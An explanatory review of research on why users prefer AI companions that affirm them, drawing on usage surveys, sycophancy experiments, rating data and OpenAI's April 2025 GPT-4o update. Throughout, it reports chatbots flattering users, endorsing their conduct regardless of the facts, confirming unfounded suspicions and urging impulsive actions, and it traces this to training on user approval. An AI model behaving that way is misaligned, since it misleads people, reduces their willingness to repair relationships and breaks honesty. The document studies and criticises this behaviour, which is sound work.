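# Why users prefer AI companions that affirm them, and what this shows about relationship quality

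## What is an affirming AI companion, and what is the question about relationship quality?

An AI companion is an AI system that a person uses for company, emotional support or personal talk. Companies sell some systems for this purpose, such as Replika and Character.AI, but a general chatbot such as ChatGPT is also a companion when someone talks to it about a divorce or a bad day. An affirming companion tends to support what its users feel, do and believe, and how they see themselves. In experiments, most people like such systems, but researchers disagree about why, and about whether liking them is a sign of a good relationship.

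### One quarrel, three replies

Suppose a woman writes to a chatbot about her sister, who came two hours late to their father's birthday lunch. The woman told her in front of the whole family that she had always been selfish, and her sister walked out. "I feel awful," the woman writes, "but she does this on purpose, and somebody had to say it."

An affirming AI might reply: "That sounds so painful, and of course you feel awful. But you were right to speak up. She knew what the day meant and she came late anyway. You're the one who holds this family together."

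A neutral AI might reply: "I'm sorry the day ended like that. Some people would think the remark was overdue, and others that it should have waited until you were alone. She may have been late on purpose, or something may have held her up."

A challenging AI, one that questions the user's view, might reply, "I'm sorry. That sounds like a miserable end to the day. What makes you sure she was late on purpose? How would you have felt if she had said that to you in front of everyone?"

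The affirming reply supports four things. It accepts a feeling (of course she feels awful), approves an action (the public remark), confirms a belief (the lateness was deliberate) and endorses a self-image (she holds the family together). Each should be judged by a different standard. The sister could probably say whether the belief is true. Whether the action was fair doesn't depend on the sister's reasons. The self-image may be accurate, but nothing in the message supports it. An AI can acknowledge the feeling without knowing anything more about the lunch.

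Accepting someone's feelings is different from approving of what they did. All three replies accept that the woman is unhappy, but only one tells her that she behaved well. The two can be hard to tell apart, because feelings often rest on beliefs. "You have every right to be furious" sounds like acceptance of a feeling, but it also implies that the sister did something to deserve the fury, which is in doubt.

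Warmth of tone is also separate from affirmation. The challenging reply above is warm, while an endorsement can be cold: "Your remark was justified. Her lateness was deliberate." People confuse the two when they talk about "nice" chatbots. A careless experiment could do the same by comparing a friendly AI that agrees with a curt AI that disagrees, since the two differ in both tone and agreement. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, gave their affirming, neutral and challenging AIs identical instructions on tone, formatting and conversational style, and varied only how they handled the user's views. They then checked that each AI behaved as intended by analysing the replies by computer and asking participants. Agreement may itself come across as warmth, so this doesn't separate the two completely, but it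 does avoid comparing an AI told to be friendly with one told to be curt.

The neutral AI, which neither agrees nor disagrees with users, matters as much as the challenging one. If people rate an affirming AI above a challenging AI, they may enjoy the affirmation or just dislike the challenge. Comparing the affirming AI with the neutral one helps to distinguish these explanations.

### Affirmation and sycophancy

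An affirming reply may be correct. Perhaps the sister really was late on purpose, as she had been to the last three family lunches, and a good friend who knew the history would also have taken the woman's side. "Sycophancy" means only affirmation that an AI gives because it pleases the user, whether or not the facts warrant it. If the sister gave the same chatbot her own account and it told her that she was right too, it would be siding with whoever was writing, regardless of what happened.

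Researchers measure sycophancy in different ways. Ibrahim and colleagues note that it is broadly defined as agreement that the case does not warrant. In practice, some studies count agreement with factual errors, while others count endorsement of the user's conduct in personal conflicts, support for political opinions the user already held, or failure to question how the user frames a request. (If the woman asks how to get her sister to apologise, replying with five good tips would imply that an apology is due.) Their own working definition, "active affirmation of user views and reasoning", leaves out whether the affirmation is warranted. The AI they call sycophantic is therefore, strictly, an affirming AI with instructions to agree, and some of what it affirmed was presumably true. This definition is reasonable for a study of what users like, but it would be a poor basis for concluding that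 every affirmation in the study was bad.

An AI can affirm users because affirmation pleases them, without having any wish to please, if its training favoured replies that people like. A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing. Its developers then ask human raters to read two replies to the same message and pick the better one. They use these picks to train a second model, the reward model, which gives every reply a score. They fit the scores so that the chance of a rater picking reply A over reply B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of two points means that about 88% of raters would pick A. Finally, the developers adjust the chatbot over many rounds of training towards replies that score highly. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In some variants, other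 AI models do some of the rating, or users' own thumbs-up and thumbs-down serve as data. The scores reflect which replies raters picked, but not why. If raters lean even slightly towards replies that take the user's side, the training pushes the chatbot that way too, whether or not the user is right. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, also note that developers typically train models for approval in brief, isolated interactions, while people go on to use them for months.

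### How many people use AI this way

Estimates run from about 4% of adults to about a third, and most of the spread comes from what the surveys count.

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, whose estimates are at the low end. About half of the adults used chatbots. One in ten used them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). The share who get emotional support from chatbots doubles among adults under 30, as the title of Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) indicates.

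*The Rise of AI Companions*, a May 2026 survey from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reported a much higher headline figure, classing 27% of American adult internet users as "AI companion users". But using a chatbot for amusement and entertainment was enough to qualify, and 66% of the group had done so. Only 38% had asked for advice on personal matters, and 20% had turned to AI when feeling lonely, or roughly 10% and 5% of all internet-using adults. These shares are very close to Pew's, so the two surveys probably differ more in their labels than in the behaviour they measured.

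British figures are higher. Kirk and colleagues surveyed a sample of 2,028 adults that matched the UK census and found that 33% had turned to AI for company, social contact or help with their feelings in the previous twelve months. That third includes someone who once asked ChatGPT how to get over a break-up, so the shares who did so weekly (8%) or daily (4%) better indicate how many people have anything like a continuing relationship. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) reports a newer survey of 2,000 UK adults, from December 2025. It found that 31% of regular users of language models used them for personal and emotional support, such as talking through problems, and that a quarter had what they considered meaningful conversations with them at least occasionally. These are shares of regular users, not of all adults,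 so they do not show growth over the earlier 33%.

The largest survey of young people about AI companions is Gallup's, which covered more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that a third of them had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice.

Most of this use happens on general chatbots. In the UK survey by Kirk and colleagues, 68% used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT and 5% used a product designed for companionship. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the same survey and suggests that these are shares of the third who reported any such use. If so, fewer than 2% of UK adults had used a dedicated companion product in this way. The American pattern is similar. In the Elon survey, 83% of companion users had used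 ChatGPT in the past six months, 64% Google's Gemini and 8% Character.AI. Among all US adults, 44% use ChatGPT and 3% use Character.AI, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026). Both sets of American figures cover use for any purpose. The Elon researchers also began by looking for users of systems like ChatGPT and Gemini, so they may have missed some people who use only a companion app. These problems don't look big enough to reverse the gap.

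Definitions that depend on marketing therefore miss most of the activity. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from a technology commission of the Virginia legislature, defines a companion chatbot as one that a company designs and markets for emotional support or social interaction. It argues that distinguishing these from other chatbots has little value for policy, since the risks come from the underlying technology and from design features that both kinds share. The same reasoning applies to the study of affirmation, because people who want comfort from a chatbot mostly use products that developers also tuned for homework, office work and search.

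### The puzzle

One respondent in the Elon survey called AI "better than a real person because it uses words that uplift me", in a written answer that the Imagining the Digital Future Center published. Another respondent wrote that AI does not care about its users but is "good at making me feel like it does", and added that giving to others is an important part of real relationships. Both may well be satisfied, but they differ over how much that satisfaction is worth.

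Three terms need to be kept separate. A *preference* is what a user chooses, or would choose, among alternatives. *Satisfaction* is how well the user rates a reply, a conversation or the whole relationship. The woman with the sister might rate the affirming reply nine out of ten and the challenging one six, but keep talking to the challenging AI because she wants to repair things before Christmas. Someone who has used only one style of AI can be satisfied with it without having shown a preference. *Relationship quality* is how good the relationship is, and people disagree about whether that is anything more than the user's satisfaction.

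Survey researchers often avoid the dispute by asking users to rate quality themselves. In the Gallup survey, almost half of the young Australians with AI companions rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland. In most countries, a medium rating was the most common. Australians may expect less of a chatbot than Poles do, or give high ratings more readily. These explanations are at least as likely as Australians having much better relationships with chatbots. Gault reports that Gallup's researchers advised caution in comparing these ratings with ratings of human friendships, because young people may expect different things from each.

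If users choose affirming companions and praise them, does it follow that the relationships are good? People who answer yes may be making any of three claims, each of which needs a different defence.

The boldest view is that the quality of a relationship with an AI is just the user's satisfaction with it. On this view, if the woman is content with her late-night conversations, they are good conversations, even if she never speaks to her sister again. The view respects people's authority over their own lives. But it also implies that no finding about the user's health, friendships or grasp of the facts could count against the relationship unless it made the user less satisfied.

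A more modest claim is that satisfaction is *evidence* of relationship quality, as a patient's report of feeling well is evidence of health. On this view, quality is distinct from satisfaction, though theories differ on what it is. A high rating supports the conclusion that a relationship is good only to the extent that the user would have rated a worse one lower. Sycophancy raises particular doubt about whether they would, because a system that approves of users regardless of the facts may get high ratings regardless of the relationship's quality.

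The last claim is that affirmation causes relationships with AI to be better. Someone could accept this and still think that users are poor judges of quality. It is also possible to trust users' ratings completely but reject the claim, arguing that good companions are rated highly because they are patient, useful and available at midnight, and would get the same ratings without taking the user's side.

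The causal claim seems the best suited to experiments, because researchers can randomly assign people to an affirming or a neutral AI and compare the results. They most often compare ratings, which can establish that affirmation raises satisfaction. To conclude that it also improves relationships, researchers must assume either that satisfaction is the same as relationship quality or that it is good evidence of quality in this setting. The experiment itself doesn't support either assumption.

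## How do experiments test the preference for affirmation, and what do they find?

Researchers test the appeal of affirmation in two main ways. In a rating experiment, each participant talks to one AI and then rates it. In a choice experiment, each participant tries several AIs and picks one. People usually rate affirming AIs somewhat higher, and in the one choice experiment that included a neutral AI, a small majority picked the affirming one. Affirmation sometimes lowers trust, mostly when it looks like flattery.

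### Rating one AI or choosing among several

A rating experiment on quarrels like the one over the birthday lunch might recruit several hundred people who have had a family row. A computer assigns each person at random to an affirming AI or a comparison AI, without telling them which. They all describe their row, talk with the AI for a few minutes and answer the same questions, such as how good the replies were on a scale from 1 to 7. Random assignment gives the two groups similar shares of touchy people, AI enthusiasts and people who were in the right. If the average ratings differ by more than chance would produce, the difference between the AIs must be the cause.

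Ratings from people who each used only one AI are good evidence about satisfaction, but they don't directly measure preference, because nobody had an alternative. An average also hides how many people liked the affirmation. A gap of half a point could mean that everyone liked the affirming AI slightly more, or that a minority liked it much more and the rest didn't care. Because each person used only one AI, researchers can also measure how that AI affected them, which is a large advantage of this design.

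In a choice experiment, each participant discusses the same problem with an affirming, a neutral and a challenging AI, in random order and under labels such as A, B and C, and then picks one. If style made no difference, each AI would be chosen about a third of the time. This measures how many people prefer each style, but not how strongly. Trying the styles side by side also makes the differences more obvious than in ordinary life, where few people put the same question to three chatbots. And because everyone has used all three, researchers can't tell how any one of them affected people's views.

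### How often AI systems take the user's side

The most detailed rating experiments are by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, which appeared in *Science*. Before testing people, they measured how often existing chatbots affirm users. They gave 11 language models three sets of text:

- 3,027 requests for personal advice that human advisers had already answered
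- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, all from posters whom the forum had judged to be in the wrong
- 6,560 statements that mention potentially harmful acts, such as lying about having sent some documents

For the advice requests and the harmful acts, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, sorted the replies by whether they endorsed what the user had done. The main measure was the action endorsement rate:

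endorsement rate = endorsing replies ÷ (endorsing replies + disapproving replies)

The headline result was that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", but on advice requests the models' rate was more than twice the human one. An earlier preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), gives the human rate as 39%, while the models ranged from 77% to 94% and averaged about 87%. The gap is therefore 48 percentage points. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* also uses percentage points, describing the published chart as placing models 38 to 55 points above the human baseline. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* (2026) described a chatbot as 49 percent more likely than a human to affirm the user's view. That is a natural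 reading of the headline result, but it greatly understates the gap, because a rate 49% higher than the human one would be only 58%.

The figure of 49 seems to be the average of three results: the 48-point gap on advice, a 51% endorsement rate on the Reddit posts and a 47% rate on the harmful acts. Only the advice result compares models with people who answered the same questions. The human rate on the Reddit posts is zero because Cheng and colleagues picked only posts where the verdict went against the poster. They report no human replies for the harmful acts.

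The Reddit result has a further weakness. The models had to give a bare verdict, and the forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, so any mistake counted as affirmation. Random verdicts would have "affirmed" about half the posters, so the average of 51% is weak evidence by itself. The differences between models are more informative. According to The Decoder, Gemini cleared 18% of the posters, mostly siding with the forum, while Qwen cleared 79%, which is hard to explain by random error.

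The advice result is the most useful of the three, but its endorsement rate excludes replies that took no explicit side, which made up 57% to 86% of each model's replies and 68% of the human ones. Cheng and colleagues left these out because human annotators couldn't agree on which were implicitly affirming and which were neutral. Across all replies, humans endorsed the user's action 12% of the time and disapproved 19% of the time. GPT-4o endorsed it 19% of the time and disapproved 2% of the time, while GPT-5 endorsed it 39% of the time and disapproved 4% of the time. Mistral-7B and Qwen endorsed users about as rarely as humans did.

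All 11 models openly disapproved less often than humans did, at rates of 2% to 7% compared with 19%. A typical person who asked one of these chatbots for advice would therefore probably have received suggestions without any judgment of their behavior. Most of the human answers came from Reddit, where strangers may be blunter than friends, so the gap between a chatbot and a friend could be smaller.

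### How people rate an AI that takes their side

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 American adults. They preregistered all three, putting their hypotheses and planned analysis on record in advance.

In two of the experiments, with about 800 people each, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum. In one dispute, a man tells his family at Christmas that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his brother's wife had a miscarriage. The brother's wife finds out and spends the rest of the day in tears. Participants read a reply that told them they were in the right or in the wrong, wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, and answered questions as if the dispute were their own. One experiment also varied whether the reply's style was warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. The other varied whether participants believed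 a human or an AI had written the reply.

The remaining experiment was closer to real use. Another 800 people recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with an AI over eight rounds of live chat. To qualify, they had to have experienced something "very similar" to one of four situations, such as leaving a sibling off the guest list for a party. Just over half of the 1,713 recruits did not qualify. The AI was one of two versions of GPT-4o. The affirming version was told to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Both were also told to be polite, respectful and empathic.

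The table shows how much affirmation changed ratings in the style experiment and the live chat. Trust ratings ran from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7. Percentages are relative to the disapproving group's average.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute, written reply (804 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the replies | +0.42 (9%) | +0.46 (9%) |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +0.27 (6%) | +0.43 (8%) |
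| Trust in the AI's integrity | +0.29 (6%) | +0.45 (9%) |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +0.54 (13%) | +0.61 (13%) |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 (62%) | +1.04 (25%) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 (28%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The experiment on human and AI authorship gave similar results. Affirmation raised participants' ratings of the replies' quality by about 15% and their belief that they were right by 43%, and it lowered their willingness to make amends by 21%. The score for willingness combined answers to three questions, about apologising, doing something to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour. In the messages participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read affirming ones.

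The effect on satisfaction is clear but not large. In the live chat, the gap in rated quality was about a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how much ratings vary from person to person), judging by the confidence interval that Cheng and colleagues give. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had used the affirming AI would give the higher rating about 59% of the time, where 50% would mean that affirmation made no difference. The percentages in the table also imply that the disapproving AI averaged about 5 out of 7 for quality, even though it was instructed to find the user's conduct morally unacceptable, so many people apparently don't mind criticism that much if it is polite.

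Affirmation changed people's opinion of their own conduct more than it changed their opinion of the AI. In the live chat, its effect on how right they felt was more than twice its effect on their ratings of quality. The effect on how right they felt was larger still in the imagined disputes, perhaps because participants there had only a paragraph of text, rather than their own memories, to weigh against the reply.

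It is hard to tell which AI caused these gaps. Cheng and colleagues describe affirmation as increasing people's conviction and reducing their willingness to apologise. But they compared an affirming AI with a disapproving one, and no group read a neutral reply or talked to no AI. The same gaps could arise if the affirming AI had no effect and the disapproving AI made people more willing to apologise. Both AIs probably had some effect. The experiments do show that the side an AI takes affects what people think and intend afterwards.

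Participants rated identical replies more highly when they thought a human had written them. The human label added 1.09 points to trust in the adviser's integrity, compared with 0.68 for affirmation. Affirmation added more than the label did to ratings of quality, trust in the adviser's competence and likelihood of returning. The label made no reliable difference to how far affirmation shifted people's judgement of the dispute, so people who rated the adviser lower were about as susceptible to its approval.

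Participants in the experiments each rated a single adviser and estimated how likely they were to return to it. This didn't test the claim in Stanford University's summary of the research, *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), that users "prefer the sycophantic models". Someone who would return to an affirming AI might be just as happy to switch to a neutral one after trying it.

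### What people choose

Ibrahim and colleagues tested choice directly in the last of their five studies. They recruited 500 American adults, who each described a personal situation on which they wanted advice. Each participant then had a three-turn chat about it with each of three AIs, one affirming, one neutral and one challenging. Participants knew the AIs only as Models A, B and C. At the end, they chose the AI they would most want to continue talking to.

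The affirming AI received 54.6% of the votes, compared with the third expected by chance. Neither the topic nor the order of the chats reliably affected the result. With 500 participants, the margin of error is a little over four points, so the true share among people like these could be anywhere from about 50% to 59%.

The other 45.4%, or 227 people, chose the neutral or the challenging AI, neither of which had taken their side. If the neutral AI had nearly tied with the affirming one, that would suggest that people mainly avoid being challenged. The split can be worked out from the chi-squared statistic that Ibrahim and colleagues report, which measures how far the votes depart from an even three-way split. Its value of 103.35 is possible only if one of the two AIs got 125 votes and the other 102. Even if the neutral AI got the 125, the affirming AI beat it by more than two to one, which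 dislike of being challenged can't account for.

Participants also gave reasons for their choice. Those who chose the affirming AI were more likely than the others to say it understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging AI to say their choice was the easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that most participants chose affirmation for how understood it made them feel and "not for the quality of its advice".

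The conclusion goes a little further than the evidence. The three groups of choosers did not differ reliably in how often they cited useful advice, so usefulness doesn't explain why people chose one AI over another. But many in every group may still have thought their favourite gave the most useful advice, which would be natural for someone who feels understood. People also gave their reasons after choosing, when they may give whatever explanation sounds sensible.

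### When affirmation lowers trust

Sycophantic chatbots tend to both praise users and agree with them. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) separated these two behaviors. They randomly assigned 224 American adults to discuss driverless cars for about six minutes with one of four versions of a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Every version opened with a balanced overview and then asked for the user's opinion. Two versions then shifted to the user's side, whichever it was, while the other two kept giving pros and cons. In each pair, one version was warm and full of praise, and the other was professional and did not praise the user.

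Participants rated how authentic the chatbot seemed on a scale from 1 to 7, with higher scores meaning more authentic. They answered questions such as whether it was pretending just to please them.

| | Took the user's side | Stayed balanced |
|---|---|---|
| With praise | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Without praise | 4.09 | 3.71 |

The chatbot scored lowest when it agreed with users and praised them, and highest when it agreed without praise. Sun and Wang estimate that these impressions affected trust, so that agreeing with users lowered trust when the chatbot also praised them and raised it when it did not. This is probably because people accept one friendly signal at face value but suspect a motive when several arrive at once. Sun says in the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* that people can often recognise excessive flattery, but that subtle agreement in a neutral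 tone is much harder to detect.

Praise and agreement also had separate benefits. Praise made the chatbot feel more like a social presence, which was associated with higher trust. Agreement left people less irritated and less inclined to look for flaws. Heavy affirmation therefore has benefits as well as a drawback, and the result doesn't show that people dislike affirmation.

The evidence for this pattern is fairly weak. The key statistical test gave p = 0.033, not far below the usual threshold of 0.05. Participants also barely noticed the praise. They rated the praising versions 4.97 for how complimentary they were and the others 4.81, although the chatbots had been given very different instructions. A larger experiment with more obvious praise might find a stronger effect or no effect at all.

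The style experiment by Cheng and colleagues offers some support, though. Affirmation raised trust in the AI's integrity by about 0.6 points when replies were machine-like, but by close to zero when they were warm and chatty. This matters particularly for AI companions, which companies usually make warm.

In *Flattering to Deceive*, an experiment described on the forum LessWrong, affirmation lowered trust more directly. Participants had to use either a sycophantic version of ChatGPT or the standard one, and could then keep using it if they found it trustworthy and useful. Those given the sycophantic version trusted it less, both in what they reported and in how they behaved. Because the experiment measured behaviour as well as self-reports, it deserves some weight against the stated intentions in other studies.

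The subject of conversation may explain much of the disagreement. Participants in *Flattering to Deceive* could check the model's output for accuracy, so they could catch it agreeing with something false. In Sun and Wang's experiment, the chatbot began with a balanced view and then abandoned it, which users could notice. When a user describes a quarrel with a sister, the chatbot has no earlier opinion to abandon, and the user usually can't check its verdict. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' live chat seem to have suspected little. In their written impressions, 7% of those with the affirming AI called it objective or unbiased, about the same as the 8% with the disapproving AI.

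### How much the designs can show

The choice of comparison probably affects the results more than anything else. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral AI because they found that people often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval. If so, comparing an affirming AI with a supposedly neutral one may understate the effect of affirmation.

Experiments can also compare an affirming AI with an ordinary chatbot that has no special instructions. Rathje and colleagues did this in experiments on political topics such as gun control, summarised in Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*. They used a validating chatbot, a challenging one and an unprompted one, plus a control group that talked to a chatbot about cats and dogs. The unprompted chatbot is a realistic baseline, but it already tends to affirm the user, so it also makes the effect of added affirmation look smaller. According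 to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, participants saw the validating chatbot as unbiased and the challenging one as biased. People may therefore give a challenging AI a low rating because they think it is unfair, and not just because they miss the affirmation.

Ibrahim and colleagues built their neutral AI in two steps. GPT-4o wrote a reply without being told to take a side, and a second pass removed any remaining validating language. This dealt with the model's habit of siding with users, but it may also have removed phrases like "that sounds hard", which accept a feeling without approving an action. If so, some of the votes for the affirming AI were for its sympathy, which a neutral adviser could also offer. A useful fourth option would be an AI that accepted users' feelings but took no position on their conduct, but none of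 these experiments included one.

Tone is a related problem. Researchers can hold it fairly constant, as Ibrahim and colleagues did, or vary it separately, as Sun and Wang did. But companies often shape a chatbot's personality through training, which makes tone and affirmation harder to separate. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2026 *Nature* study by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, which found that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. So a company that tries only to make its companion friendlier may also make it more affirming. If users then like the new version better, the company won't know which change they liked.

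Most participants were paid to take part. Cheng and colleagues, Ibrahim and colleagues, and Sun and Wang all recruited Americans through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. The participants often discussed real problems, but they did so because a study asked them to. For the live chat, the researchers chose ambiguous, low-stakes conflicts to avoid distressing anyone. Someone who opens a companion app after a break-up has chosen to use it and may be much more distressed than the participants were. Such people might value affirmation more, or they might have grown tired of it. Cheng and colleagues found no personal trait, including how much people used AI, that reliably changed the effect of affirmation on ratings. This makes a large difference between casual and regular users less likely, but we can't infer from it how affirmation affects people who are attached to a particular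 companion.

A single conversation is also a poor model of a long relationship. In three turns, a participant can notice that an AI is pleasant, but not that it approves of everything. The woman with the sister might enjoy hearing that she was right about the lunch, then value the compliment less after hearing the same about her boss, her neighbour and her ex-husband. But commercial AI companions can remember their users between conversations, which the AIs in these experiments could not. Penn State describes research in which a model's agreeableness rose most when it stored a short profile of the user. Long-term users may therefore get more affirmation than any participant did, and it may be better tailored to what they like to hear.

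Finally, the experiments used old models. Cheng and colleagues measured endorsement rates between March and August 2025, on models such as GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and those rates may not hold for the chatbots people use now. The findings about users should last longer, because the researchers controlled the AI's behaviour through instructions instead of relying on its natural tendencies. Even so, Cheng and colleagues, Ibrahim and colleagues, and Sun and Wang all used GPT-4o, and Ibrahim and colleagues were still using a November 2024 version in the spring of 2026. A better model might question people more tactfully, so that fewer of them prefer the affirming AI. It might also agree with them more subtly, in the plain tone that Sun and Wang's participants found the most authentic.

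## What do ratings and complaints from everyday use show?

Outside experiments, evidence about what users like comes from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under chatbot replies, companies' own tests, and what people write online. Nobody pays these users to talk to an AI, which removes one weakness of the experiments. They tend to rate affirming replies higher. But in April 2025, users complained that ChatGPT flattered them too much, and four months later others protested when OpenAI took away a model they found warm.

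### What a thumbs-up records

Suppose the woman who quarrelled with her sister clicks thumbs-up under the reply that told her she was right to speak up. The click shows that she liked something about the conversation at that moment, perhaps the approval, the sympathy or just the speed of the answer. It doesn't show that she preferred the affirming reply to the neutral or challenging one, because she never saw those. Her rating also won't change if her sister stops answering her calls the following week.

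People also choose whether to click at all. Researchers usually summarise the clicks as a positivity rate:

positivity rate = thumbs-up ÷ (thumbs-up + thumbs-down)

If 1,000 people use a chatbot, and 40 click thumbs-up and 10 click thumbs-down, 80% of the ratings are positive, although 950 people gave no rating. If a more flattering version leads 30 of those 950 to click thumbs-up, the share rises to 87.5%, even if several hundred of the others find it slightly tiresome but don't rate it.

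Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 563,612 rated conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from October 2024 to November 2025. Users gave 79.8% of them a thumbs-up. They warn that users may be more likely to rate conversations that were notably good or bad, so the rated ones may not be typical. The share with a thumbs-up rose from about 73% in December 2024 to 84% in October 2025. This may be because Claude improved, but the mix of people who leave ratings may also have changed.

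### Ratings of potentially harmful conversations

Sharma and colleagues wanted to know whether users like conversations that could harm them. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's real values, so the researchers mostly measured "disempowerment potential", the potential for a conversation to have one of these effects. It has three kinds:

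- Reality distortion potential: the AI could leave the user with false beliefs, for example by confirming a suspicion without evidence.
- Value judgment distortion potential: the user hands moral judgments to the AI, for example by asking it whether they are a good person.
- Action distortion potential: the user hands over personal decisions, for example by having the AI write every message to a partner.

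Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind. More than 95% of Opus's grades fell within one level of a human's. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model that always answered "mild" would fail only on the severe cases.

The researchers applied this method to 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe cases were rare. The most common, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). But about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software. Reality distortion potential most often came from sycophantic validation and most often concerned what other people were thinking or feeling.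 Telling the woman that her sister was late on purpose would be an example of both.

Sharma and colleagues analyzed the separate set of rated conversations. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher positivity rate than the average of about 80%, so the difference can't be more than about 20 points. The pattern was similar across subjects, so it isn't just that people rate personal conversations more generously than technical ones.

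The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had already happened. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, and then told Claude "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their values in this way or had adopted value judgments that weren't their own, but stayed above average when users had come to believe something false.

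The obvious explanation is that ratings fall when users notice the harm, and people who believe something false don't know it. This fits the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which few people suspected the affirming AI of bias. However, the method exaggerates the difference in ratings. It counted regret as a sign of a distorted action, and people who regret taking advice will naturally rate it badly, while it counted remarks like "you've opened my eyes" as a sign of a false belief, and people who say that will probably give a good rating. The result shows that misled users can be very satisfied, but it is a poor guide to how often this happens.

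Timing may also explain part of the higher ratings for conversations with disempowerment potential. These conversations became more common after May 2025, when ratings of all conversations were also higher, but Sharma and colleagues compared them with the average for the whole period. If they had all taken place from June 2025 onwards, the fair average for comparison would have been about 83%, not 80%, so timing could account for up to three percentage points of the difference.

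A bigger problem is that disempowerment potential covers much more than affirmation. Two of its three kinds involve users who hand over a judgment or a decision, and people can like being told what to do without wanting to hear that they are right. In a related test, the researchers had an AI grade pairs of replies to invented users. One user had a deadline, a pile of laundry and no lunch, and asked the AI to "just decide for me". A reply that told the user to stop and eat counted as supporting disempowerment, but one that gave the same advice and added "you know your body and your work situation better than I do" did not. Many people would reasonably prefer the first reply, so the high ratings may partly reflect a liking for clear instructions.

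The same test examined whether choosing the replies that a reward model scored highest would favour disempowerment. Claude wrote 32 replies to each of 360 invented conversations, and choosing the top-scoring ones made little difference in either direction. This reward model had been trained for honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, so users' liking for disempowering replies doesn't have to carry over into a chatbot's behaviour, and much depends on how developers use the ratings.

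### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an added reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

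A small shift in weight can be enough to do this. Suppose that training scores each reply by a weighted average of a main quality score and a score based on thumbs. A frank reply gets 6 for quality and 5 for thumbs, while a flattering one gets 5 and 8. If thumbs carry 10% of the weight, the frank reply wins by 5.9 to 5.3. If they carry 30%, the flattering reply wins by 5.9 to 5.7. (These numbers are invented, as OpenAI did not publish its weights.)

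In an A/B test before the update's release, users seemed to like the new model. In these tests, OpenAI gives a small number of users the new version and compares it with the old one. It looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies shown side by side, and how much people use the product. The direct comparisons make this better evidence than ratings alone. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, reports that, according to four employees, users preferred the replies of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

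Some staff had doubts about the update, but accounts of those doubts differ. OpenAI says that some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. The Decoder, summarising the New York Times investigation, writes that the team responsible for the model's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. In both accounts, the company released the update because of the favourable user data. OpenAI has since described that decision as "the wrong call".

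By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something had gone wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. It began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

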